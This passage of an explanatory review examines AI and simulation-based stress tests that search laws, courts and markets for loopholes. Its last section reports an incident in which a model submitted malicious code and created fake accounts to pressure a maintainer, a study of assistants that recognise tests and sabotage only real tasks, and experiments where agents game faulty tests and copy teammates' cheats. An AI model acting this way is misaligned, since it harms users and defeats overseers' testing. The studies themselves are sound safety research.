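| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
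| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The learner kept finding exploits until the end. In the drug patent and credit card environments, its later plans reused the same mechanism but described it in terms that fitted the patches. Many of the patches banned the visible conduct that earned points but left the underlying weakness in place. For example, if a patch allows a company only one lawsuit per patent, the company can split its invention into more patents and sue just as often.

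The patches did have some effect, since the later exploits generally earned fewer points than the best early ones. That matters to a designer who wants to limit the damage. But a law with 58 extra restrictions may also prevent honest companies from doing ordinary business, which the experiment didn't measure. A tester could check for this by running a set of legitimate plans through the rules after every patch.

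Heavier penalties were even less effective. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, the learner took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. A plan that complies with the rules rarely triggers a penalty, so raising penalties does little to discourage it.

### What the simulator and judge can establish

In these experiments, Gemini scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged whether a plan matched a historical amendment, so one error about a regulation could affect all three tasks.

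Liu and colleagues tested Gemini's matching on 100 pairs of plans and amendments. Gemini's verdict agreed with the human verdict on 93, a good result given that the first two annotators agreed with each other on only 83. In three of the seven errors, Gemini labeled a plan an exploit even though the plan did what the amendment required, such as removing a pre-ticked consent box.

This task was easier than the one the tax models had failed, because Gemini only had to recognise loopholes already known from history to work. When a plan matches no known amendment, someone must judge whether it would work at all. Such plans made up 12.8% of the learner's distinct exploits under the real rules. Gemini rated the learner's strategies 2.8 out of 4 for feasibility on average, but no lawyer confirmed that the unmatched ones would work. Liu and colleagues say that experts must check any such proposal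 before anybody acts on it. The learner's own review would not be enough, because it recognised only 37% of the loopholes it discovered as exploitative.

The scoring was less reliable than the matching. For 64 plans, pairs of annotators checked whether Gemini had translated the text into a reasonable set of actions. Both annotators accepted all 18 cases where Gemini had recorded no action, but only 34 of the 46 where it had recorded at least one. Training rewards depended on these translations, so some plans earned points for actions that weren't clearly in the text.

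A learner could exploit that weakness instead of the rules. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans, each in both orders, and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and they take this as evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its plans to the simulator's preferences. But the test doesn't rule this out, because reinforcement learning can make a high-scoring phrase more common even if the model can't explain or predict its effect on the score.

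The simulator also needs lists of actions and consequences, which a new bill doesn't supply. For the real rules, the researchers prepared these lists after the loopholes had become public. Someone testing a new bill would have to write them before anyone knew which actions mattered, so this method can miss exploits for the same reason a coded simulator can.

### Planted flaws in legislation

Testers can avoid the problem of published loopholes by planting new ones. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, did this to measure whether models could find a particularly disruptive kind of legal flaw. The name comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a weakness the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Their definition has five conditions:

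- The flaw is a new discovery about how one or more laws work.
- It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law doesn't count.
- It seriously disrupts government or another part of society.
- It takes weeks or months to repair.

Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members held a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The flaw caused this disruption without anyone needing to profit from it, so a legal zero-day doesn't have to be an exploit. The straddle strategy doesn't meet the definition, because it would benefit one taxpayer without disrupting the government.

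Lawyers wrote each test puzzle by changing a clause on which much of a real law depended. In one case, they narrowed some technical definitions in a way that looked harmless but legalized conduct the law should have prohibited. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models received the original and altered versions, without internet access, and had to act as reviewers looking for serious flaws before the law took effect.

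*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises the journal version, which used nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models, at 10%, followed by o3 at 6.7%, while o4-mini scored lowest, at 1.9%. Gemini made ten attempts at each puzzle, so its score amounts to nine correct answers out of 90. The margin of error on that score was 13.5 percentage points, so the results don't establish which model was best.

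The scores also depend on the judge, o3, which was one of the models being tested. It agreed with the lawyers on all 25 answers used to check it, but a judge that is wrong 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 25 right. An 11% error rate would be higher than any of the scores.

Repeated searches can be useful even when single attempts usually fail. The models solved five of the nine puzzles between 3% and 30% of the time and never solved the other four. If attempts are independent, ten tries have a 97% chance of finding the flaw in a puzzle with a 30% success rate, but only a 26% chance when the success rate is 3%. The reviewer would still have to pick out the right answer. This was easy in the test because the lawyers knew where they had put the flaw, but a parliamentary office wouldn't know.

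The puzzles were partly easier than real legislation, because the models could compare the two versions and the lawyers had cut the laws down to the relevant parts. But each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, which made it harder, since a model that found a different genuine flaw received no credit. Diakopoulos expects models with internet access to do much better. He argues that governments should already be scanning their existing laws and new drafts.

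### Exploits in court procedure

A litigant can also harm an opponent through a series of permitted steps, whatever the merits of the case. For example, a company can keep asking for documents until the other side can no longer afford its lawyers. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates such contests with a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge who decides partly at random. The rules here are again written in code. The parties choose from 13 actions, such as requesting documents or offering a settlement, and a program works out the costs. A bankruptcy filing, for instance, blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps.

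Badhe compared four kinds of litigant. The first followed simple hand-written rules, and the second asked GPT-4o for each move. The third learned which general tactic to use and left the details to GPT-4o. The fourth learned its moves by reinforcement learning over 300 cases against the rule-follower. With settlements counted as half a win, the reinforcement learner won 74% of its cases, the tactic learner 57%, GPT-4o 43% and the rule-follower 25%. Head to head, however, the reinforcement learner had an advantage only over the rule-follower, the opponent it had trained against.

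To measure abuse, Badhe combined four quantities into an exploit score:

0.35 × (opponent's fees / own fees) + 0.25 × (opponent's burden / (1 + own burden)) + 0.25 × settlement pressure + 0.15 × rule compliance

Settlement pressure is high when a litigant with a weak case makes many offers, and the last term falls when the judge penalises the litigant. In one typical recorded case, a party repeatedly requested moderate numbers of documents, which raised the other side's costs, and made settlement offers between requests. Each request was small enough to avoid a penalty.

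Badhe flagged any case with a score of at least 0.6, and most cases qualified. But two evenly matched parties with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would score almost 0.6 before making any settlement offers, so a flag doesn't distinguish abuse from ordinary, expensive litigation. The hand-written litigant had the highest scores, between 23 and 25 on average, while the reinforcement learner scored about 1. The hand-written litigant imposed the most costs, but it had learned nothing and won least often, so the experiment provides little evidence that learning to win leads to procedural abuse.

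The effect of penalties is also unclear. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploit scores, but the reported averages hardly change. The average score is 24.6 when the judge's tendency to impose sanctions is 0.10 and 25.7 when it is 0.90, with wide margins of error. Badhe had no court records to compare with the simulation, and real judges can respond to abuse in ways the simulated one can't, such as limiting the number of documents a party may request.

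## How well simulated participants stand in for real ones

Like Badhe's, which lacks court records, most of the searches described so far show what a simulated participant would do under a set of rules but include little record of what real participants did. Evidence on how well the two agree comes from back-tests, forecasts made before a rule took effect, and comparisons of simulated and real participants in the same setting.

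Back-tests such as SocioHack's show that a search can find a known exploit, but knowing the answer in advance may have helped the tester or the model. They are also little use for measuring false alarms unless the tester counts the proposed exploits that nobody ever tried.

Forecasts avoid the problem of hindsight, but they have to be precise enough that they could turn out wrong. Other things change at the same time as the rule, so a forecast can come true for reasons the simulation left out.

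When simulated and real participants face the same rules and payoffs, differences in behavior come from the participants themselves. Most comparisons of the two take place in laboratories, where students play for a few euros, and firms with more at stake may behave differently. Qubic's campaign on Monero was a rare chance to compare simulated and real behavior on a live system.

### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

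Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, priced shares in sixteenths of a dollar until 2001. In the late 1990s, a company called BiosGroup built a simulation to predict the effects of switching to cents, though nobody knew yet when the switch would happen.

One concern was that smaller price steps would make it cheaper to jump the queue. Suppose a pension fund bids $20 a share for 50,000 shares. A trader who wants to buy first has to bid one step more, which is 6.25 cents a share when prices move in sixteenths of a dollar but only 1 cent after the switch. If the price then rises, the trader profits. If it starts to fall, the trader can sell to the fund at $20 and lose only the step. The builders called such strategies parasitic.

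*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes simulated investors and market makers, or dealers, trading a single stock. Some investors traded on a rough estimate of its value, and others followed recent prices. The dealers had better information because they could see the investors' orders. Nasdaq supplied records that identified the dealer behind each trade, so the model's builders could imitate real dealers' strategies. They also included agents that learned by trial and error, to look for strategies no real dealer had discovered.

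Nasdaq switched to cents over six weeks from 12 March 2001. The table sets the forecasts beside the outcomes that Outkin reports.

| Forecast | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect information less well | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| Trading volume will rise by 15% to 600% | None given |
| Investors' wealth may change in either direction | Some types of investor did not benefit |
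| Market makers will change strategy abruptly | Clearly supported |
| Quotes may cluster more at certain prices | Significant clustering |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More stepping in ahead of customers' orders |

This record is weaker than it looks. The model's builders made the comparison themselves, relying largely on a study by Nasdaq's own researchers (Darley and Outkin 2007, chapter "Validation"). Almost any rise in volume would have fitted the second forecast, and almost any result would have fitted the third. The fourth forecast had a precedent, since market makers had already changed strategy abruptly in 1997, when the minimum price step shrank from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar.

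The forecast about parasitic strategies matters most for a stress test, and events seem to have confirmed it. But the same forecast follows from the arithmetic in the pension fund example, so its apparent accuracy doesn't show that the simulation added anything. Outkin also cites the later growth of high-frequency trading, which he attributes only partly to the smaller steps.

### Britain's electricity market

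From 1990, power stations in England and Wales sold their output through the Pool, a daily auction that paid every station the same price. In March 2001 the New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA) replaced it. Under NETA, generators sold directly to suppliers, the companies that serve homes and businesses, until three and a half hours before delivery. The system operator then bought or sold electricity to balance the network. A company that had contracted for too little paid a high price for the shortfall, and one with too much received a low price for the surplus.

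Early in 2000, a large electricity company worried about the reform prompted two researchers at London Business School to build a simulation. Bunn and Oliveira (2001), in *Agent-based Simulation*, modelled 24 generating companies with 80 plants, and 13 suppliers, trading the same winter day 200 times. Each agent learned how far above or below the previous day's price to bid, choosing from ten ranges. After each day it ranked the ranges by expected profit multiplied by the bid's chance of acceptance. It then used the top-ranked range about 75% of the time, the second 19% and the third 5%, so it kept trying alternatives.

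Bunn and Oliveira did not systematically compare their results with what followed. They remark only that their off-peak prices were consistent with forward prices in summer 2000 and close to those of NETA's first months. On the last simulated day, the price outside the two busiest hours averaged about £16.70 per megawatt-hour, while off-peak forward prices had averaged £22. *The review of the first year of NETA* (2002), by the energy regulator Ofgem, allows a rough check of some other results.

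| Simulation | NETA's first year |
|---|---|
| The operator's purchases and sales equal 2.2% of forward trade if suppliers misjudge demand by 5%, and 3.7% if they misjudge it by 10% | About 2% of demand |
| A wide gap opens between the prices for shortfalls and surpluses | The gap fell from £70 to £17 per megawatt-hour |
| Flexible plants become more valuable | They earned better rewards than under the Pool |
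| Suppliers earn more if they all contract for 15% less than they expect to need | Suppliers typically contracted for more than they needed |

Bunn and Oliveira set how much the simulated suppliers contracted for, so the last row is not a failed forecast, although it looks like one. Compared with full cover, contracting for 15% less raised suppliers' profit by about £1.70 per unit, because lower demand pushed prices down, while contracting for 15% more cut it by about £12.60. A supplier that contracted for less on its own would have hardly moved the price and would have risked paying heavily for its shortfall. The simulation showed that this form of collusion was profitable but did not test whether suppliers could reach it. Bunn and Oliveira wanted a later version to let suppliers decide how much to contract for.

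The simulation also produced prices of £319 and £509 in the two busiest hours. Bunn and Oliveira left these hours out of most of their analysis because the prices had not settled. Ofgem's figures for peak prices come from annual contracts, so the simulated prices can't be checked against them.

Even a detailed forecast of NETA's prices would have been hard to judge. Wholesale costs fell by 40% between 1998, when the government first proposed the reforms, and 2002, but Ofgem partly attributed this to cheaper fuel, spare capacity and more competition among generators. The real rules also kept changing, while the simulated ones stayed fixed. The balancing code received 72 proposed modifications in its first year, and some of the changes helped narrow the gap between the two prices.

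### The inquiry into two generators

Before NETA began, the regulator asked the larger generators to accept a licence condition that banned the abuse of market power. Six groups agreed, but AES and British Energy refused. The regulator referred those two to the Competition Commission, which had to decide whether leaving their licences unchanged would harm the public.

Bunn and Oliveira (2003), in *Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation*, adapted their model for this inquiry to test whether either company could profit by withholding, which means shutting one generating unit to raise the price its other units earn. Each company could also hold some capacity back from the forward market to sell during balancing. Bunn and Oliveira ran each strategy twice under each of three winter demand levels and three summer scenarios, and compared it with offering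 full capacity. The table gives the *t*-statistic for each change, which measures how large the change is relative to random variation. They treated values above 2.2 as significant.

| Who shuts a unit and holds back capacity | Forward price | AES's profit | British Energy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 2.61 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| British Energy | 2.37 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Both | 3.55 | 2.29 | 3.04 |

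Either company acting alone could raise the price, but profits rose significantly only when both withheld. The paper's conclusion states that AES alone could not significantly influence the forward price, which contradicts the 2.61 in its results.

The missing profits are a null result from 12 runs, and the *t*-statistics don't show how many pounds were at stake. The runs may also have been too short, at 50 simulated days each. In a separate test, Bunn and Oliveira ran one winter scenario ten times for 400 days. On day 50, prices in a busy hour still ranged from £18.60 to £34.10 across the ten runs. By day 400 the range had narrowed to £17.60–£22.70, and the average had fallen from £24.60 to £19.80. In the busiest hour, prices never settled. Bunn and Oliveira add that changing demand and fuel costs make coordination harder for real companies than in a simulation that repeats the same day.

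In December 2000 the Competition Commission decided against imposing the condition. Its report, *AES and British Energy* (2000), defined market power as a generator's ability to raise prices profitably while "acting independently", so profits that required both companies to withhold would not have met the definition. The Commission thought AES was unlikely to gain from withholding, largely because of a long-term contract at its biggest plant, which the published model did not include. It thought British Energy might have an opportunity in summer 2001 if the Pool was still running, but that the risk would probably outweigh the reward.

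The simulation does not appear in the Commission's published summary, so its influence on the decision is unclear. Bunn and Oliveira do not report checking whether either company later withheld capacity.

### People and pricing algorithms in one market

Laboratory comparisons avoid many of these difficulties because the researcher controls everything except the participants. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) put people and Q-learning algorithms in the same pricing game. Two or three sellers with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Werner treats 1 as the competitive price, and sellers jointly earn most at 4.

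The algorithms learned by playing one another in simulation. Werner then chose a successful one, stopped it from learning and had it play against people. The participants played three games with different opponents, and each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round.

| Sellers | Average price with two sellers | Average price with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
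| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms, the rest people | – | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

A tester who used two algorithms to represent two human sellers would have predicted almost the full monopoly price, far above what people charged. With three sellers, the error depended on how much experience the people had. Their prices averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, by which point they no longer differed significantly from the algorithms' prices.

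The algorithm's effect on prices also depended on who the other sellers were. It charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 in the previous round, or if every seller had charged 1, and otherwise it charged 1. Two copies of it return to the high price soon after a price cut. A single person can get it to charge 4 again by charging 1 for a round, but two people have to do so in the same round, which probably explains why adding one algorithm to a market with two people lowered prices. Werner compares the two-seller results with the German petrol stations, where margins rose only when both neighbours had adopted software. Because the algorithm could not learn during the experiment, the results don't show what would happen if it and its human rivals kept adapting to each other.

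### Language models in laboratory markets

Language models learned from human writing, so they might seem better stand-ins for people than Q-learners. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating a classic experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own limit, the most they can pay or the least they can accept. They post offers in a continuous double auction for five rounds. Making every worthwhile trade would mean about six trades per round at around $2.00, and Smith's human traders came close to this without anyone telling them the price. The table shows the fifth round, with the models' results averaged over ten runs.

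| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 improved its offers a cent at a time and rarely accepted one until buyers' and sellers' prices had almost met, so many rounds ended before it traded. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the 300-turn limit on each round, and Struski and colleagues concede that a higher limit might have produced more trades.

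If language models fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding, a price above that level is weak evidence of collusion. Repeated one-cent price cuts are ambiguous for the same reason.

Language models also differ from real participants in asset markets. In laboratory experiments, people often push an asset's price far above anything it can pay out, and the price then collapses. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) found that language models did not reproduce these bubbles. A designer who tested a new exchange only with such models might wrongly conclude that it was safe from bubbles.

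### Matching students to schools

The ways simulated participants differ from people can also make a rule work better. School authorities often ask students to rank schools and then use a fixed procedure to assign places. Under a *strategy-proof* procedure, no student can gain by submitting a false ranking.

Suppose three schools, North, South and West, each have one place. Ana and Ben both prefer North, then South, then West. Carla prefers South, then North, then West. North's priority order is Ben, Ana, Carla, and South's is Ana, Carla, Ben.

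The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final. Ana and Ben apply first to North, which admits Ben. Carla applies first to South and gets the place. South is full by the time Ana applies there, so she ends up at West, even though she had priority over Carla at South. If Ana had falsely listed South first, South would have admitted her.

Under *deferred acceptance*, schools accept students only provisionally. North again turns Ana away, and she applies to South, which now drops Carla to take her. Carla applies to North, which prefers Ben, and then goes to West. Ana gets into South by ranking the schools honestly, and no false ranking could have got her into North.

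| Procedure | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, everyone honest | West | North | South |
| Boston, Ana lists South first | South | North | West |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | South | North | West |

People often misreport their preferences even under deferred acceptance, because they don't see that honesty is safe or don't trust the procedure. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that language-model agents were honest substantially more often than people in comparable experiments, including under a variant of deferred acceptance that gives students better matches overall but is not strategy-proof.

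Incentives did not fully explain the agents' honesty, however. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which students in effect exchange their priorities, did not always produce more honest rankings than the variant that isn't strategy-proof. One possible reason is that the models tend to state the preferences in their instructions whether or not lying would help them. Honest rankings from simulated agents are therefore weak evidence that a procedure is hard to manipulate. An authority testing the Boston mechanism could see honest rankings and later face agents whose owners had told them to get the best possible place.

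### Proxy or specimen

These experiments give designers good reason to doubt that a language model can stand in for a person. But in some institutions language models will themselves participate, bidding or applying on behalf of their owners, and a tester can then run the same model that will take part. GPT-5.4's reluctance to trade makes it a poor guide to Smith's human traders, but an exchange that expects GPT-5.4 among its customers would want to know about that reluctance.

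A simulated test is useful only to the extent that its participants behave like the real ones. Changing the model, the prompt or the mix of participants can change the result, as happened when Werner's algorithm interacted with people instead of copies of itself.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured how much the trading rules and the choice of model matter. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade once per period, with the same values, costs and profit instructions throughout. Only the rules varied:

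- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches buyers with sellers.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and each buyer picks one or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept the best standing offer or post their own.
- In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers with sellers at random, and each pair trades if their proposals overlap.

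The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that each model achieved.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
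| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

A designer choosing between a double auction and bargaining would pick the auction after testing with Claude and bargaining after testing with Gemini, each by more than 45 points. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14% when buyers did. The experiment had no human subjects, so it can't show whether people would divide the gains the same way.

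Seemingly minor design details can also matter. Chupilkin's double auction gave each trader one turn per period, while Struski's allowed up to 300 turns per round. GPT-5 achieved 89% of the possible gains in the first, and the newer GPT-5.4 never exceeded 67% in any round of the second. The two markets also differed in size and in the traders' values, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap. A tester could measure its effect by rerunning the same model with only the number of turns changed.

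## Whether a test today protects against more capable AI

A tax law can stay in force for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months. The agents that test a law before it takes effect will therefore be much weaker than some of those that later look for ways around it. A designer who relies on the test anyway is assuming five things:

1. The simulator contains the moves that a capable participant would use.
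2. The search is at least as strong as that participant's own search.
3. The agents behave in the test as they would in use.
4. Experts can sort real exploits from false ones as fast as the search produces them.
5. The designer can change the rule before anyone uses the exploit, and the change holds.

If any of the first three premises is false, the test can miss exploits. If the fourth or fifth is false, the test can find exploits that nobody closes in time. The test can still be worth running, because the designer can fix any real exploits it finds. The premises determine how much confidence a rule deserves after it passes.

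### Moves the simulator leaves out

A tester can list only the moves that somebody has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Few simulators of a rulebook would include moves like these.

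A simulator can also miss a problem because it leaves out an old law. In 1974 the IRS ruled that when a company swaps its own shares for shares in another company, the shares it receives have a basis of zero. A low basis usually means more tax on a later sale, so the ruling looked safe for the Treasury. Van Durme and colleagues describe how the accounting firm PwC later combined it with a rule on cash that American companies bring home from foreign subsidiaries. The subsidiary put its cash and some of its own shares into a new American company in return for that company's shares. The tax depended on the basis of those shares, which PwC said was zero under the 1974 ruling. A simulator of the ruling alone would not have revealed this problem. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy became known.

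Testers can reduce this problem by having language models read the surrounding law and propose moves that nobody listed. Some institutions control which moves are possible. An exchange accepts only certain types of order, and blockchain software rejects invalid blocks, so a simulator can include every move made inside the system. Moves made outside it, such as Qubic's publicity campaign or pressure on an official, need other safeguards. Giving the simulated attacker extra powers as a precaution can backfire, as it did with the rushing adversary in the blockchain simulations.

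### Search strength and early access

A test that finds no flaws does not rule out flaws that a better search would find, and searches are improving. In 2025, the best model that Sadler and Sherburn tested found 10% of the flaws planted in legislation. In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts reported in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that language models had found a substantial number of previously unrecorded flaws in German law.

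In one of their examples, Germany's constitution requires every regulation to cite the statute that authorises it. Any provision that the cited statute doesn't cover is void. In July 2026 the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's working papers confidential. The amendment cited subsection 1 of the relevant law, but the power to regulate the council is in subsection 1a. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, which could help someone who wants to see the papers.

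These results don't measure progress precisely, because nobody knows how many flaws German law contains. Bruce Schneier, who in 2021 proposed testing tax law with AI, commented on the German findings in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026). He thought the technique was at an early stage but "definitely something that's coming".

Software companies have tried giving defenders a head start. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but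 an unclear practical gain in the ability to find them, which is what a stress test needs.

Developers could give tax authorities and market regulators the same early access. But two months is rarely enough to amend a law, and the arrangement doesn't cover developers who refuse to take part. Even with the same model, agencies may not be able to search for loopholes as thoroughly as private advisers. Van Durme and colleagues expected tax advisers to afford the necessary computing power more easily than the IRS or academic researchers.

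Early access would help most with rules that are still in draft, partly because there is less to search. In an example from Van Durme and colleagues, checking one new text against each of 100,000 existing legal texts takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair takes about five billion. This advantage shrinks for complicated schemes, because checking the new text against every *pair* of existing texts also takes about five billion comparisons. Tax advisers can run the same search once the draft is public, so the drafter's advantage is being able to search before they do.

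A different approach is to search every possibility. Scott Shapiro, who has co-taught a Yale course on security, law and logic, starts from this idea in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026). Microsoft used a program called a model checker to catch faulty device drivers before release. Shapiro expects that software could similarly spot legal loopholes before lawyers do, because it applies rules more strictly than the people who wrote them.

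A model checker examines every state that a formal model can reach. If it completes the search and finds no violation, a more capable adversary can't find one in that model either. That result would be much stronger evidence than a learning agent's failure to find a violation. But someone must first translate the law into a formal model and define a violation, and an error in either could hide an exploit.

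### Agents that can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system could do something similar without anyone programming it to. The system would need to pursue a goal consistently and be able to tell a test from real use.

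They illustrate the problem with a coding assistant that may want to sabotage its users' software. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. Once released, it performs 10,000 real tasks. The table compares three cases.

| The assistant's behaviour | Chance of passing | Acts of sabotage after release |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances | Less than 1 in 20,000 | About 100 |
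| Recognises tests and sabotages only real tasks | 100% | Up to 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and picks the rate that serves it best | About 37% | About 10 |

In the last case, the assistant gains only from sabotage and does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. A test it can't recognise therefore catches it more often than not, and also limits the damage if the assistant passes. More tests may not help if the assistant expects a clue that appears only in real use, because it can behave well until it sees the clue. In a market, the clue might be a payment from a real bank account.

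This danger is greatest if a regulator certifies agents that firms submit. When a tester instead searches for exploits, it rewards the agent for finding them, so an agent pursuing the reward has no reason to hold back. A Q-learner can't suspect that it is being tested. A language model might still refuse to look for exploits because of its developer's training, as the SocioHack learner often did when told explicitly to find a loophole.

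Testers can measure a model's effort by planting flaws in the real text. A model that reports only the planted flaws provides better evidence that the text has no others than a model that reports nothing, unless it can tell which flaws the testers planted. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge two opposing views of the wider problem and consider neither proven. Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to detect deception by examining a model's internals. Others expect testing to fail against superintelligent systems and to create a false sense of safety.

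### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that behave honestly when tested one at a time may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks such as writing code to recognise the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

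Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Only 4% of agents cheated when their record contained only honest work, compared with 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. If the honest agents planted alongside it stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later.

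Part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the team instructions rather than from having teammates. Those instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. A test of a single agent can therefore miss cheating just because it doesn't tell the agent how the institution decides what to accept.

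The effect wasn't universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheating also broke an explicit rule. Agents might copy a loophole more readily, since using one breaks no rule, but Vaid did not test this.

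Rule designers should still take the result seriously, because many institutions accept submissions automatically. If tax-filing agents share records of accepted returns, one successful scheme could spread to all of them. A stress test can include such a shared record, and it should also check what happens after the authority rejects a scheme. Rejection gave only partial protection in Vaid's experiments. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

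### Sorting real exploits from false alarms

Van Durme and colleagues argue that a search should accept more false alarms to miss fewer exploits. Tax lawyers are good at judging whether a strategy is plausible once they see it, but bad at foreseeing it.

This works only while lawyers can review the plans fast enough. Suppose a search produces 100,000 tax plans, of which 100 work, and a language model screens them with the error rates o3 had in tests by Blair-Stanek and colleagues. It would pass nearly all the working plans along with about 33,300 faulty ones. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spent one hour on each, the review would cost about $33 million. A screening model that passed only 1% of the faulty plans would reduce the cost to about $1.1 million.

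Testers can also reduce the work by grouping plans that use the same mechanism and starting with those that would cost the most revenue. Some flaws are easier to check than others. A lawyer can confirm the German citation error by comparing one regulation with two subsections of a statute, but whether a tax shelter works may depend on how a court would view several transactions together.

The tester has a harder task than the taxpayer, who can stop after finding one good plan. Closing one exploit leaves the others open, so the tester has to keep searching.

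### Repairing the rule in time

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for software flaws, has for years given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Legislatures rarely act that quickly. In the Belfer Center essay, Schneier pointed out that it can be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should fix a flaw in tax law, and that the repair can then take years. Even an acknowledged mistake can wait. Congress took two years to undo the error in the 2017 tax law that had left bereaved military families with surprise bills, which it did in the SECURE Act of December 2019. (Schneier's essay, from 2021, wrongly describes the error as still unfixed.)

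An amended statute applies to everyone at once, unlike a software patch, which protects only the people who install it. Agencies can also act much faster than legislatures, as the IRS did over property tax prepayments in 2017. A legislature could therefore let a regulator suspend or adjust a provision when someone finds an exploit, but that would reduce democratic control. Under Germany's citation rule, which is meant to limit such delegated powers, a hurried repair that cited the wrong subsection could itself be void.

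A rule is easiest to repair before it takes effect, when the drafter can change a sentence without disturbing anyone's plans. Vaid's experiments suggest another reason to act early. An honest agent's warning worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

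The repair also has to last. Patches that ban only the visible conduct often fail, as they did in SocioHack. A lasting repair has to remove whatever makes the conduct profitable, as taxing average income would remove the gain from bunching.

### Defences that need no foreknowledge

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that nobody predicted. Britain has had one since 2013, which HMRC can use against arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions. American courts have similar doctrines, such as requiring a transaction to have a purpose other than saving tax. These defences don't depend on a simulator's list of moves or the strength of a search, so they cover some schemes that a stress test misses.

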